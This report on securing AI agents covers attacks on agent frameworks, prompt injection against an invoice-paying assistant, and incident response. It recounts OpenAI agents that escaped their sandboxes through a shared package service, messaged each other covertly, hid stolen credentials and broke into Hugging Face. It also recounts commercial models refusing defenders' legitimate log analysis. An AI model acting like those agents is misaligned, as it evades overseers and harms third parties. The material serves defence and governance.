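| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security first, fewer features | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | As little code as possible | 7 | 8 | 1 |

All four agents let one user extract another user's secrets, and all four sent unauthorised messages to outsiders. Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result to its focus on security and its smaller set of features, which made some attacks impossible to try. But the same number of attacks succeeded against Nanobot, and it blocked more of the attacks that applied to it. Nanobot's core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code. The researchers had also switched on its sandbox, which is off by default, and the sandbox stopped all five attacks aimed at it.

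Both of the agents with the fewest successful attacks are small, which fits the idea that attackers can't misuse a feature that doesn't exist. But the four agents differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the benefit came from size. Partial protection was a common problem. IronClaw's sandbox covered tools that the agent called directly but not those it reached through MCP, and one attack still changed IronClaw's configuration.

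These results came from an open-weights model, Qwen3.5. When Pirch and colleagues reran the attacks with GPT-5.5, the number that worked fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw and from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. By that count OpenClaw, the unprotected agent, was slightly safer, so a cautious model is clearly worth having. But OpenClaw's safety depended almost entirely on the model's refusals, and the researchers hadn't reworded their attacks to get around those refusals. IronClaw's safety barely changed with the model because software enforced most of it.

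### The assistant redesigned

The company can rebuild its assistant this way. The approach suits invoices because the work is repetitive, so an engineer can write the program once instead of having a model write a new one for each request.

The invoice reader can still read attachments but has no tools. It returns only a purchase order number, an amount, a due date and the account number printed on the invoice, and the program rejects anything in another format. The program then looks up the order in the company's records to get the supplier's name and bank account. The printed account number no longer affects where the money goes. The program only compares it with the one on file and sends the invoice to the clerk if they differ.

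The payment tool rejects any payment larger than the amount left on the order, and it stops when the day's payments reach €10,000. A person must approve any payment over €5,000. The assistant can write to a supplier only at the address on file, using a fixed message with the order number, amount and date filled in. It can't open the payroll folder, and it can't edit the approved list, the orders or its own rules. The clerk can read its notes on suppliers, but they aren't used in making payments.

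| Attempted harm | Result after the redesign |
|---|---|
| An email tells the assistant to pay a thief's account | Impossible |
| An attachment tells it to send the payroll file to a stranger | Impossible |
| A note planted in March changes a payment in June | Impossible |
| Planted text makes the reader misstate an amount | Possible, up to what remains on the order |
| A supplier bills for work it never did | Possible, up to what remains on the order |
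| A thief persuades a member of staff to change a supplier's bank details | Possible |
| Someone floods the inbox to delay payments | Possible |

These actions are impossible only if the code is correct and there is no other route to the bank or the files. These rules concern account numbers, amounts and addresses, which a monitor can check exactly.

The false invoice is the hardest of the remaining harms to prevent. Suppose a consultant has an order for up to forty hours at €90 an hour, works thirty, and bills for forty. The order number is real, the amount is within the limit, and the money goes to the right account, so the assistant overpays by €900 without breaking any rule. The company could check an invoice for goods against a warehouse record of what arrived, but it may have no independent record of a consultant's hours.

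The company can at least calculate the most it could lose. If it has sixty open orders with an average of €2,000 left on each, it can't lose more than €120,000 to false invoices unless somebody creates or increases an order. With a limit of €10,000 a day, losing that much would take at least twelve working days, and the money could go only to suppliers the company already knows.

In return, the assistant can no longer pay a new supplier, process an invoice without an order number, act on a change of bank details, or answer a supplier's question in its own words. If ten of the forty daily messages need one of these actions and each takes six minutes, the clerk spends an hour a day on them, which the company may well accept. A research assistant whose tasks differ every day would lose much more of its usefulness under rules this strict.

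### Who writes the rules?

The redesign works because the accounts department does the same job every day. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that most agents don't, and that their rules have to change with each request. A model could write the rules, but the software would enforce any mistakes in them. The paper proposes translating requests into precise rules and verifying the translation. Nobody can yet do this reliably, because the meaning of words such as "sensitive" depends on context.

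Even when the list of destinations is correct, a fixed rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from telling an approved one too much, as Tran and colleagues point out. For example, an agent that may contact a restaurant-booking service could pass on a customer's medical details. They suggest using fixed rules for clear-cut requests and a model to judge the rest, although that judgment brings back the uncertainty that fixed rules avoid. Similarly, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

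Labels also become less useful as a model combines more sources. If it writes a summary from ten emails and the payroll file, the system must treat the summary as both secret and untrusted to be safe. After enough steps, all the data carries every label, and the rules block nearly everything. Endorsement is one way to avoid this, but it carries the risk that Garby and colleagues' two successful attacks showed.

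### Who reads the approval requests?

Many of these designs send difficult cases to a person, but Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its rule can fail. If the assistant asks the clerk to approve all forty messages each day, the clerk gets 8,800 requests over 220 working days. When only one or two of those are fraudulent, the clerk has little reason to keep reading them closely. If the assistant asks about only three unusual payments a day, the clerk gets 660 requests a year, and each can show exactly what is wrong, for example by putting the old and new account numbers side by side.

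Some developers are reducing the number of approval requests by having a model judge actions in place of the user. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several plans. Users no longer have to approve routine commands, but the decision again depends on a model that an attacker may be able to fool.

### When the enforcing software fails

The software around the model can also have flaws, and Garby and colleagues found several in CaMeL's interpreter. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a piece of text, the interpreter can treat the result as trusted. Labels can also go missing when a program skips a step. For example, a program might set a marker to "yes" and change it to "no" only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the marker never gets a "secret" label, even though anyone who sees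 it learns that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues wrote Randori's interpreter in Lean and proved that it doesn't leak in these ways, but an engineer still has to label the data sources correctly.

A more serious failure happened at OpenAI in 2026. During internal training and testing, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with each other and send requests to the internet. Without direction from an outside attacker, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

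*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this sandbox failed because it broke the principles, not because no sandbox can hold a capable model. The package service could make requests that the agents couldn't, so mediation was incomplete. The agents could also all write to it, so it connected runs that were supposed to be separate. This explanation is convincing for this incident, but it came afterwards, and OpenAI has far more security expertise than a typical company with an accounts assistant.

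The reply is stronger for small systems. Engineers can read a rule, check it against the code and tighten it, and if the code is correct, a tighter rule never permits something that the old one forbade. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. The company's payment check compares a few numbers and may fit on one page. A general-purpose package service is much harder to inspect, and the company will have to trust one as well if it later lets the assistant install its own tools.

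## What can detection, repair and recovery achieve once prevention fails?

The software that enforces the assistant's limits may have a flaw, as OpenAI's package service did, so the company needs a plan in case an intruder gets past it. A system fails well if a breach affects little of it, someone notices the breach soon, and the company can undo the damage. The security writer Bruce Schneier helped to popularise the phrase "fails well". A ship with separate hull compartments fails well because a hole floods only one of them. If a single password protects a whole customer database, the system fails badly because anyone who learns the password gets every record.

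Designers can arrange in advance for some damage to be reversible. Suppose the bank holds each of the assistant's payments for two days before sending it. A dishonest supplier finds a way to draw the full €10,000 a day, and the company notices after three days. It can still cancel the last two days' payments, so it loses €10,000 instead of €30,000. The hold also makes honest suppliers wait two days longer for their money.

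Recovery protects integrity and availability much better than confidentiality. Defenders can restore a deleted or altered file from a backup, but they cannot take back a copy that an intruder has made, however quickly they respond.

### Reach, speed and time

The time after a breach has three parts. Detection lasts from the intruder's entry until somebody realises what is happening. Containment lasts from then until the intruder has lost all access, and recovery until the system works normally again and its owner has reason to trust it. If the intruder's access reaches V records, the intruder copies r records an hour, and detection and containment take D and C hours, the number stolen is

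min(V, r(D + C)).

Recovery adds the cost of working without the system for as long as that takes.

Suppose the company keeps 120,000 records. The table compares a slow thief, who copies 2,000 an hour, with a fast one, who copies 20,000.

| Defence | Records lost to the slow thief | Records lost to the fast thief |
|---|---|---|
| One store, 30 hours to detect and 10 to contain | 80,000 | 120,000 |
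| One store, 15 hours to detect and 10 to contain | 50,000 | 120,000 |
| Twelve stores with separate keys, 30 hours to detect and 10 to contain | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One store, 15 minutes to detect and contain | 500 | 5,000 |

The fast thief empties the single store in six hours, so halving a detection time of 30 hours saves nothing. Faster detection helps only if the whole response takes less than six hours. Splitting the store limits what either thief can take, as long as that thief has only one of the twelve keys. If the company keeps all the keys in one place, a thief who gets in there can take everything.

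Böhme and Moore's advice to wait and see what breaks therefore suits the divided store better than the single one.

### How fast intruders move

Intruders were getting faster before AI agents did much of the work. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* puts the average time from entry to data theft at nine days in 2021 and two days in 2024. In a fifth of the 2024 cases, it was under an hour. A later report by the firm's incident-response team, Unit 42, covers more than 750 incidents in 2025 and gives a time of 72 minutes, down from 285 in 2024, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*. Both reports show the time falling, but the second probably measures something else, perhaps only the fastest attacks, since two days and 285 minutes can't both be the average for 2024.

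Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which a human attacker set the goals and made the important decisions while AI agents carried out the intrusion. The agents finished in under ten hours what Unit 42 estimates would take human teams about two weeks. If that means eighty working hours, the agents were roughly eight times as fast. They mostly found passwords and keys that gave them more access than intended and used each one to look for the next, without needing any previously unknown software flaw.

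This is a single case, the two weeks are an estimate, and Unit 42 sells protection against such attacks. The evidence that the attacker used leading AI models is partly the attacker's own claim, made to Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations, and partly traces Unit 42 found that are consistent with it. Earlier in 2026, Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, had judged that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences. Most of the advice that followed the ransomware case is indeed old: limiting permissions, keeping logs, and requiring several people to review changes to important code. A review rule of this kind stopped the agents from planting backdoors in the victim's cloud settings.

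The advice changes most for containment. The agents had set up several ways back into the network, so closing them one at a time would have let the attacker use those still open to make new ones. Unit 42 recommends an automated procedure that cancels credentials, ends sessions and isolates accounts all at once. For the company's assistant, one command should cut off the inbox, the shared files, the payment tool and every other connected service. Someone has to list these connections before an attack and update the list whenever the accounts department connects a new tool.

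### Permission to pull the plug

A company can also be slow to respond because nobody dares to act. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, recommends measuring the time from detection to containment and deciding in advance which steps can happen automatically and which the security team may take without asking. Lorica cites a case in which Google saw an attacker go from one compromised cloud resource to a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, which is too fast for a team that has to wait for a meeting before it can act.

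How readily to pause a system depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose pausing the assistant for a day costs €100 in extra work for the clerk, and leaving an intruder in control of it for a day costs €10,000. The company should pause it whenever the chance of an intrusion exceeds 1%. A hospital needs stronger evidence before switching off its patient records. Automatic pauses also give attackers a new target, since anyone who can set off the alarm can stop the payments.

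### What Hugging Face's defenders did

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation reached Hugging Face's production systems. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they were active there for about two and a half days, from Saturday 11 July until the security team cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

Hugging Face's detection software worked better than the company's response to its alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that nobody raised the priority of the early alerts, so the signals weren't connected while the attack was spreading. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's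 defences had blocked many attempts over several days without anyone reacting. Security software often classes a blocked attempt as informational, but a long run of them can mean that somebody is still trying to get in. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face would have had to respond much sooner to stop the agents from gaining broad access. The agents went from one machine to administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers that work together) in under 13 hours, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). If Hugging Face had halved its response time to 30 hours, the agents would still have had that access for most of a day.

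Limits on what the agents could reach had mixed results. The controls on Hugging Face's credential stores blocked 84 operations, but one object that the agents opened held 136 keys. The agents gained permission to change source code, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes and no altered software among its published packages. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test they were taking.

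Some of that restraint came from the intruder. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face says the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. A thief or saboteur with the same access could have done far more damage, so the outcome is weak evidence of how well the defences would hold next time.

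To recover, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It had to identify the affected credentials from more than 17,000 recorded actions. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had disguised the rest, so a defender who relied on that search alone would have left the other three-quarters in use.

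### When the defenders' models refuse

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading models from commercial providers. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

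Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards. It advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run in-house, and the security training organisation SANS recommends the same. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security chief Diana Kelley objects that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the refusals. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, partly addresses this. Cybersecurity organisations can apply to use it, though applying during an attack is probably too late. The public version, Fable 5.2, uses the same underlying model with strong cybersecurity safeguards.

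An investigation is harder to trust when it relies on AI that was involved in the incident. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident and had more than 70,000 messages and files to review. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the intrusion. They don't believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm that. A company should not use an AI assistant to investigate that assistant's own actions.

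### What another team had already seen

OpenAI took much longer than Hugging Face to understand what was going on, and it had more chances. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report give the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet when it wasn't supposed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
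- On 5 July, after another alarm, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the package service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and later rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, the agents regained access to the internet by another route.
- On 19 July, a further alarm led to a wider investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, which had announced the breach on 16 July.

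The leaders of the 5 July response didn't know about the agents' message exchange or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. They mistook a sign of coordinated agents for a faulty service, repaired the service, and restarted the evaluations that had caused the trouble. Rebuilding a system removes an intruder's tools, but the intruder can return if the cause remains. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery that the models had broken into another company.

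Jake Williams, an adviser at IANS, criticises OpenAI for not adding monitoring once it knew agents were targeting the package service. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is a poor guide to how the system would perform in the next one. An earlier alert also might not have led to action, since the people who received the June alarm decided to do nothing.

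A change in OpenAI's rules may therefore matter more. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping.

OpenAI reports that by 20 July responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages, and begun rebuilding an entire cluster along with its database and storage. OpenAI later locked away the main model involved and stopped all work with it.

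### The race to patch

Detection and containment deal with intruders who are already inside. Patching, which means installing a software maker's repair for a known flaw, can close the way in if it happens before the attack. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. If attackers start using a flaw on the seventh day, a firm that takes the median time to patch it is exposed for 80 days.

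Heaton (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, which studied 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. The median gap between a flaw's publication and its listing was 272 days. Only 23% were listed within a week, and 47% took more than a year.

The estimated benefit of faster patching depends on which of these figures is used. By Heaton's dates, a firm that patched everything within 30 days would have fixed about 70% of the flaws in time, and patching within seven days would have raised that share only to 77%. By Rapid7's figure, a firm that takes 30 days patches too late to prevent at least 71% of exploitation.

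Part of the disagreement comes from how the gaps are measured. A catalogue records when officials confirmed and listed an attack, which may be long after the first one, so Heaton's gaps are too long. Rapid7's report covers the third quarter of 2026, while Heaton's figures include flaws that had been public for years, and attackers may well have become faster. But Heaton's warning about old flaws holds even if the median is wrong, because attackers keep using them, and a company that patches only newly reported flaws remains exposed to those attacks.

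Nobody can patch everything at once. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock counts 57,883 published vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, about 240 a day, and 674 that catalogues listed as exploited in the same months. The site warns against dividing one number by the other, partly because more organisations can now file vulnerability records, which raises the first count. The list of exploited vulnerabilities is short enough for a company to compare with its own software, and is a sensible place to start patching. Updating quickly also carries a risk, because a new release can itself be malicious, as some LiteLLM versions were.

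### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. Attackers and defenders can use the same tools, so the debate is about which side gains more.

Because defenders own the code, they can search it for vulnerabilities before release, with full access to its design, and one repair can protect every customer. After the July incident, Willison noted that the release notes for the repaired package software listed eight vulnerabilities whose discovery was credited to OpenAI. All users of that software could then fix them, though agents had already exploited some.

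A software maker gains an advantage by searching for flaws before attackers do. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI model can find 90 of them. If the maker uses that model and fixes those 90, an attacker with an equally good model whose blind spots are unrelated can be expected to find nine of the remaining ten. An attacker with the same model may find none. Shared blind spots therefore help the defender here, although they weaken layered defences. The advantage lasts only until a better model comes out, when the maker has to search again before attackers do. Programmes that give defenders early access to new models are meant to provide that head start. It may be short, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of the models in the July incident.

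The argument that attackers have the advantage starts with what happens after the search for flaws. If customers take 87 days to install repairs for the 90 flaws, attackers have that long to exploit them, and the published repairs may show where to look. Some old systems never get repairs. An attacker needs only one opening, loses little when an attempt fails, and faces no safety rules or approval meetings. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July campaign achieved nothing, but the campaign still succeeded. noze quotes Hugging Face as saying that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

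Much therefore depends on who has to install the repair. AI probably favours a firm that runs its own online service, because the firm can find a flaw and fix it for every user the same day. Attackers probably have the advantage when thousands of organisations must each install the repair, especially small ones with nobody to do it. Both situations apply to the company with the accounts assistant, since its vendor can update the assistant centrally but its own staff maintain the computers and shared folders.

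Searching code also misses the weaknesses that mattered most in the ransomware case, which were exposed keys and accounts with too much access. Defenders can use agents to search for those too. The attacker in Unit 42's case had agents write an 80-page report on the victim's security, with dozens of findings. The victim could have had much the same report written a month earlier and fixed the problems it listed.

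### Which measures have evidence behind them?

Segmentation means dividing a system so that access to one part doesn't give access to the rest. In real attacks, segmentation and permission limits like the redesigned assistant's refused 84 operations at Hugging Face and blocked backdoors in the ransomware case. Nobody reran those attacks without the controls, so we don't know how much damage they prevented. The cases do show that segmentation usually fails at a shared key or an account with too much access.

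The evidence for short-lived credentials comes from many more cases. According to BusinessWorld, Unit 42 found identity weaknesses in 90% of the incidents it investigated. The security firm GitGuardian cites an IBM report that breaches beginning with stolen credentials take up to 186 days to identify, because using a valid credential looks like normal activity. If a credential expires after an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it, even if nobody notices the theft. LiteLLM's master key leaked in May and still worked in October, but a key that expired after a month would have stopped working by then. Expiry does little against an intruder who can keep issuing new credentials.

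None of these incidents publicly tested backups, so the argument for them rests more on logic. Backups let a company refuse to pay a ransom for locked files, but they don't stop a thief from publishing stolen ones. They must also go back further than an intrusion can stay hidden. If an email plants a false note in the assistant's memory in March and the company discovers it in June, every backup made in between contains the note. If the company keeps only thirty days of backups, it has no clean copy to restore. With a detection time of 186 days, it would need more than six months of backups, or a record of where each note came from.

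A backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete, or to need a password stored only on the lost system. Once a quarter, the company can wipe the copy of the assistant it uses for security tests, rebuild it from the backup with new credentials, and measure the time until it can pay an invoice correctly.

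## What should cybersecurity professionals be responsible for?

The company hasn't decided who will run that quarterly drill, so the security team, the assistant's vendor and the accounts department could each assume that one of the others is responsible for it.

When something goes wrong, it can be similarly unclear whether it is a problem for the security team. Suppose that in the week after the model update, the assistant overpays nine suppliers by a total of €7,400. The invoice reader has been reporting the balance at the foot of the page, which includes bills the company has already paid, instead of the amount of the new invoice. No rule stops the payments, because each one goes to the right account and stays within the purchase order. All nine suppliers use the same invoicing software, whose maker changed the invoice template that week. The new model may have misread a harmless template,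 or somebody may have planted text in the template to mislead it.

### Defending against adversaries

On the narrow view, security staff are responsible only for defending infrastructure and data against adversaries. NIST's incident response guidance reflects this view. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes it as guidance for cybersecurity incidents, in which an AI system can be the victim or target. NIST plans to update it for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. This division determines only what each document covers, but security teams that work from the guidance will probably divide their responsibilities the same way.

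The best argument for limiting cybersecurity professionals to defending against adversaries is that adversaries adapt to defences, unlike most other causes of harm. Defending against someone who studies the defence takes unusual skills, and a team that also investigates every invoice an AI assistant misreads has less time to use them. The accounts department can handle those errors, since it already corrected wrong payments before it had an assistant.

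Even a narrow view of the job can extend beyond servers and networks. In CyberScoop's *AI security’s ‘Great Wall’ problem*, David Schwed, an executive at an AI infrastructure company, wants the threat model to include data suppliers, plug-ins, agents and the people who can change any of them, because attackers will target whoever controls access. Schwed rejects the idea that AI security is mainly about securing the cloud, and describes the job as reducing the odds of a breach, detecting it quickly and limiting the damage.

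A team often learns the cause of an incident last. The overpayments are a cybersecurity incident if someone planted text in the invoice template, but not if the model misread it. Finding out which happened could take days, and somebody has to stop the payments before then.

A single event can also be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's policies or controls. (US agencies now often write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Prompt injection doesn't count as the primary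 cause of a control incident, because the attacker gave the agent an instruction. By these definitions, the July breach was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

### Answering for every forbidden action

On the broad view, security staff are responsible for every prohibited action, whether an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims caused it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this view to engineering, with a monitor that blocks forbidden actions whatever their cause. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* applies it to organisations, arguing that an agent with a badly defined goal and too many permissions can do harm without malicious intent. For example, an agent told to "resolve a customer issue" might open restricted records or accept contractual terms.

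The practical argument for this view is that a payment limit, a log and a pause button work the same way whether the cause is a thief or a misreading, so one team may as well run them. Separate teams for attacks and errors would watch the same log and disagree over who should handle an alert.

Security staff often don't know what is forbidden. The company's lawyers have to decide whether an agent may accept a supplier's terms, and the manager who hired a consultant has to judge whether the consultant really worked forty hours. NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of a control incident includes breaches of "implicit" policies, so a team responsible for every control incident would have to answer for breaches of rules nobody had written down. The company's security staff also can't change a model's aims, because only a developer with access to its training can do that.

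Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, also says that an organisation stays accountable for the actions its AI agents choose. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the security team should be responsible for those actions within the organisation.

### Dividing the work

Under the shared view, each duty belongs to whoever can carry it out. The model developer trains and tests the model. The deployer, here the company, decides what to connect it to. Security staff build and monitor the controls. A risk owner, someone with the authority to accept a risk on the organisation's behalf, decides how much residual risk is tolerable.

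Richard Holland, who advises customers of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks the head of security must now understand how an organisation's systems, suppliers and data depend on each other, but that people across the organisation should decide how much risk to accept and which connections should exist (TechFinitive, *The AI reality check*). *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft by Witte (2026), similarly recommends reporting technology risks to senior leaders through risk registers, which are running lists of an organisation's risks.

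The main difficulty is that problems can fall between people's duties. In the nine-supplier case, the provider trained the new model, the vendor installed it, the company accepted the update, and another firm changed the template. Each can plausibly blame one of the others. Liability rules may settle who pays, but only after something has gone wrong. Gaps can also occur within one company, as when OpenAI's responders missed a warning that their colleagues already had. Amer and colleagues accept that different people should choose a policy, enforce it and rely on it, but insist that dividing the work "must not erase the responsibilities attached to it".

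The shared view is still the most workable of the three, as long as every duty has one named holder. It can also borrow from the other two by using broad controls, which don't depend on the cause, and leaving the investigation of adversaries to the people trained for it.

### Fewer failures, or none at all

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) contrast two standards for how much defenders should have to achieve. Cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety, in their account, aims to make sure that no attack gets past the safety mechanisms.

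Yampolskiy and Spellchecker distinguish ordinary security from the safety of superintelligent systems by the consequences of failure. When ordinary security fails, someone loses money or privacy, or occasionally their life, and the defenders can learn from it and try again. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker consider failures of narrow AI, which is built for one domain, equally serious. A superintelligent system might destroy everything the first time its safeguards failed, leaving no chance to try again.

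They then argue that the stricter standard cannot be met. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" states that every security system eventually fails, and that if one hasn't failed yet, "just wait longer". They don't prove this, but cite a long history of picked locks, prison escapes and broken codes as evidence. No observation could refute the claim, a criticism Herley makes of security claims in general.

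The claim has some support, because small yearly risks usually add up over time, as do the risks from repeated attacks. But it is too broad to apply to narrow guarantees, such as the rule that the assistant pays only listed accounts.

The contrast between narrow and general AI also fits today's agents badly. The company's assistant runs on a general-purpose model that could do many other jobs, but the surrounding software limits the damage from a failure by restricting what the assistant can spend or reveal. The assistant's permissions therefore matter more here than how general its model is.

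Yampolskiy and Spellchecker make a more useful comparison with people. Laws, education and punishment have never guaranteed that any person is safe, and the best a society can do is reduce dangerous behaviour to a level it can survive. Employers already work this way. Since no company can promise that its clerks will never steal, many make sure that no clerk can empty the account alone.

### Proper care and promised results

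Lawyers in France and some other countries distinguish an obligation of means from an obligation of result. Under the first, a doctor owes a patient proper care but doesn't promise a cure. Under the second, a carrier that agrees to deliver a parcel breaks the agreement if the parcel never arrives, however hard the driver tried.

A security team can't reasonably be held responsible for a result that no known method can guarantee, such as that no prompt injection will ever succeed against an AI assistant. For prompt injection, the team can only be responsible for taking care to test the assistant, limit its permissions, monitor it and fix problems. But a company can fairly require an engineer to guarantee that the assistant will never pay an account that isn't on a set list, provided the engineer controls the code, the list and every route to the bank.

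The standard of no failures can therefore be a professional duty only for narrow rules like this one. For everything else, it works better as a condition for connecting the system. If a single failure would be intolerable and nobody can rule it out, the risk owner, who decides whether to connect the system, has a duty to say no. If the security team had a duty to prevent every failure, the risk owner could approve the system and leave the team to take the blame.

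Outsiders find it hard to judge whether a team has met its duty of care, because a careful team can still suffer a breach and a careless one can avoid breaches for years by luck. An investigator therefore has to look at what the team knew and did at the time. For this, the team needs to keep records of its tests, its warnings and who overruled them, and the investigator needs a standard to compare those records with.

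### Where official documents draw the line

Governments have started to write such standards. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general security framework to AI. Like the narrow view, it excludes everything beyond cybersecurity. But it also recommends making a human responsible for an AI system's actions, and does not limit this to actions an attacker caused.

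NIST's draft profile leaves each organisation to decide who that human is. For organisations securing their own AI systems, it gives this decision the lowest of three priorities, which looks like a mistake, since several of the other duties depend on it. Comments on the draft closed in January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In November, *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

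NIST, NSA and CISA's guidance of October 2026 goes further towards the broad view, because it covers control incidents, which can happen without an attacker. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. Johnson (2026) points out in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance is also voluntary.

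The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary too, but it divides the work more explicitly. Its thirteen principles assign tasks to developers, system operators and data custodians. Developers, for example, should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. The European standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. Although the advice is voluntary, a company can make it binding on a vendor by citing the standard in their contract.

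Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and a separate provision covers outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour, for example by poisoning its training data. The Article thus covers both causes, as the broad view recommends, but "appropriate" and "as possible" describe care more than a guaranteed result. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so suppliers need to check which date applies to their products.

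An assistant that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act. If it isn't, the company's duties will come mostly from its contracts and from general laws, such as those on data protection, and the company will have to decide much of the division of labour itself.

US officials haven't settled that division either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report from a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

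### Who has the skills?

The NICE framework, which many US employers use to describe cybersecurity jobs, includes AI security as an area of competence. NIST's 2024 description of that area covered protecting AI from attack, containing it where people use it, and countering its malicious use. Containment goes beyond the narrow view of the job as defending against attackers, because an agent may need containing even when nobody is attacking it.

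Many teams don't yet have these skills. In the 2025 workforce study by ISC2, which certifies security professionals, about four in ten respondents said their team needed AI skills, more than named any other skill. ISC2 also sells training, and respondents were judging their own teams, so the figure is better evidence of where professionals feel unprepared than of what they can do.

Responsibility for AI systems is also unsettled. In a 2025 survey by ISACA, another professional body, just under half of respondents had helped to develop their employer's AI policy, up from about a third the year before. If that is typical, many security teams have to protect AI systems under rules they did not help write. Megas and colleagues recommend documenting the skills each role needs and giving staff enough authority and budget to manage AI systems. They also want users to learn when a model is likely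 to be wrong and what to do about it. Someone like the clerk, who has read thousands of invoices, often has that knowledge.

### Three questions for any division of duties

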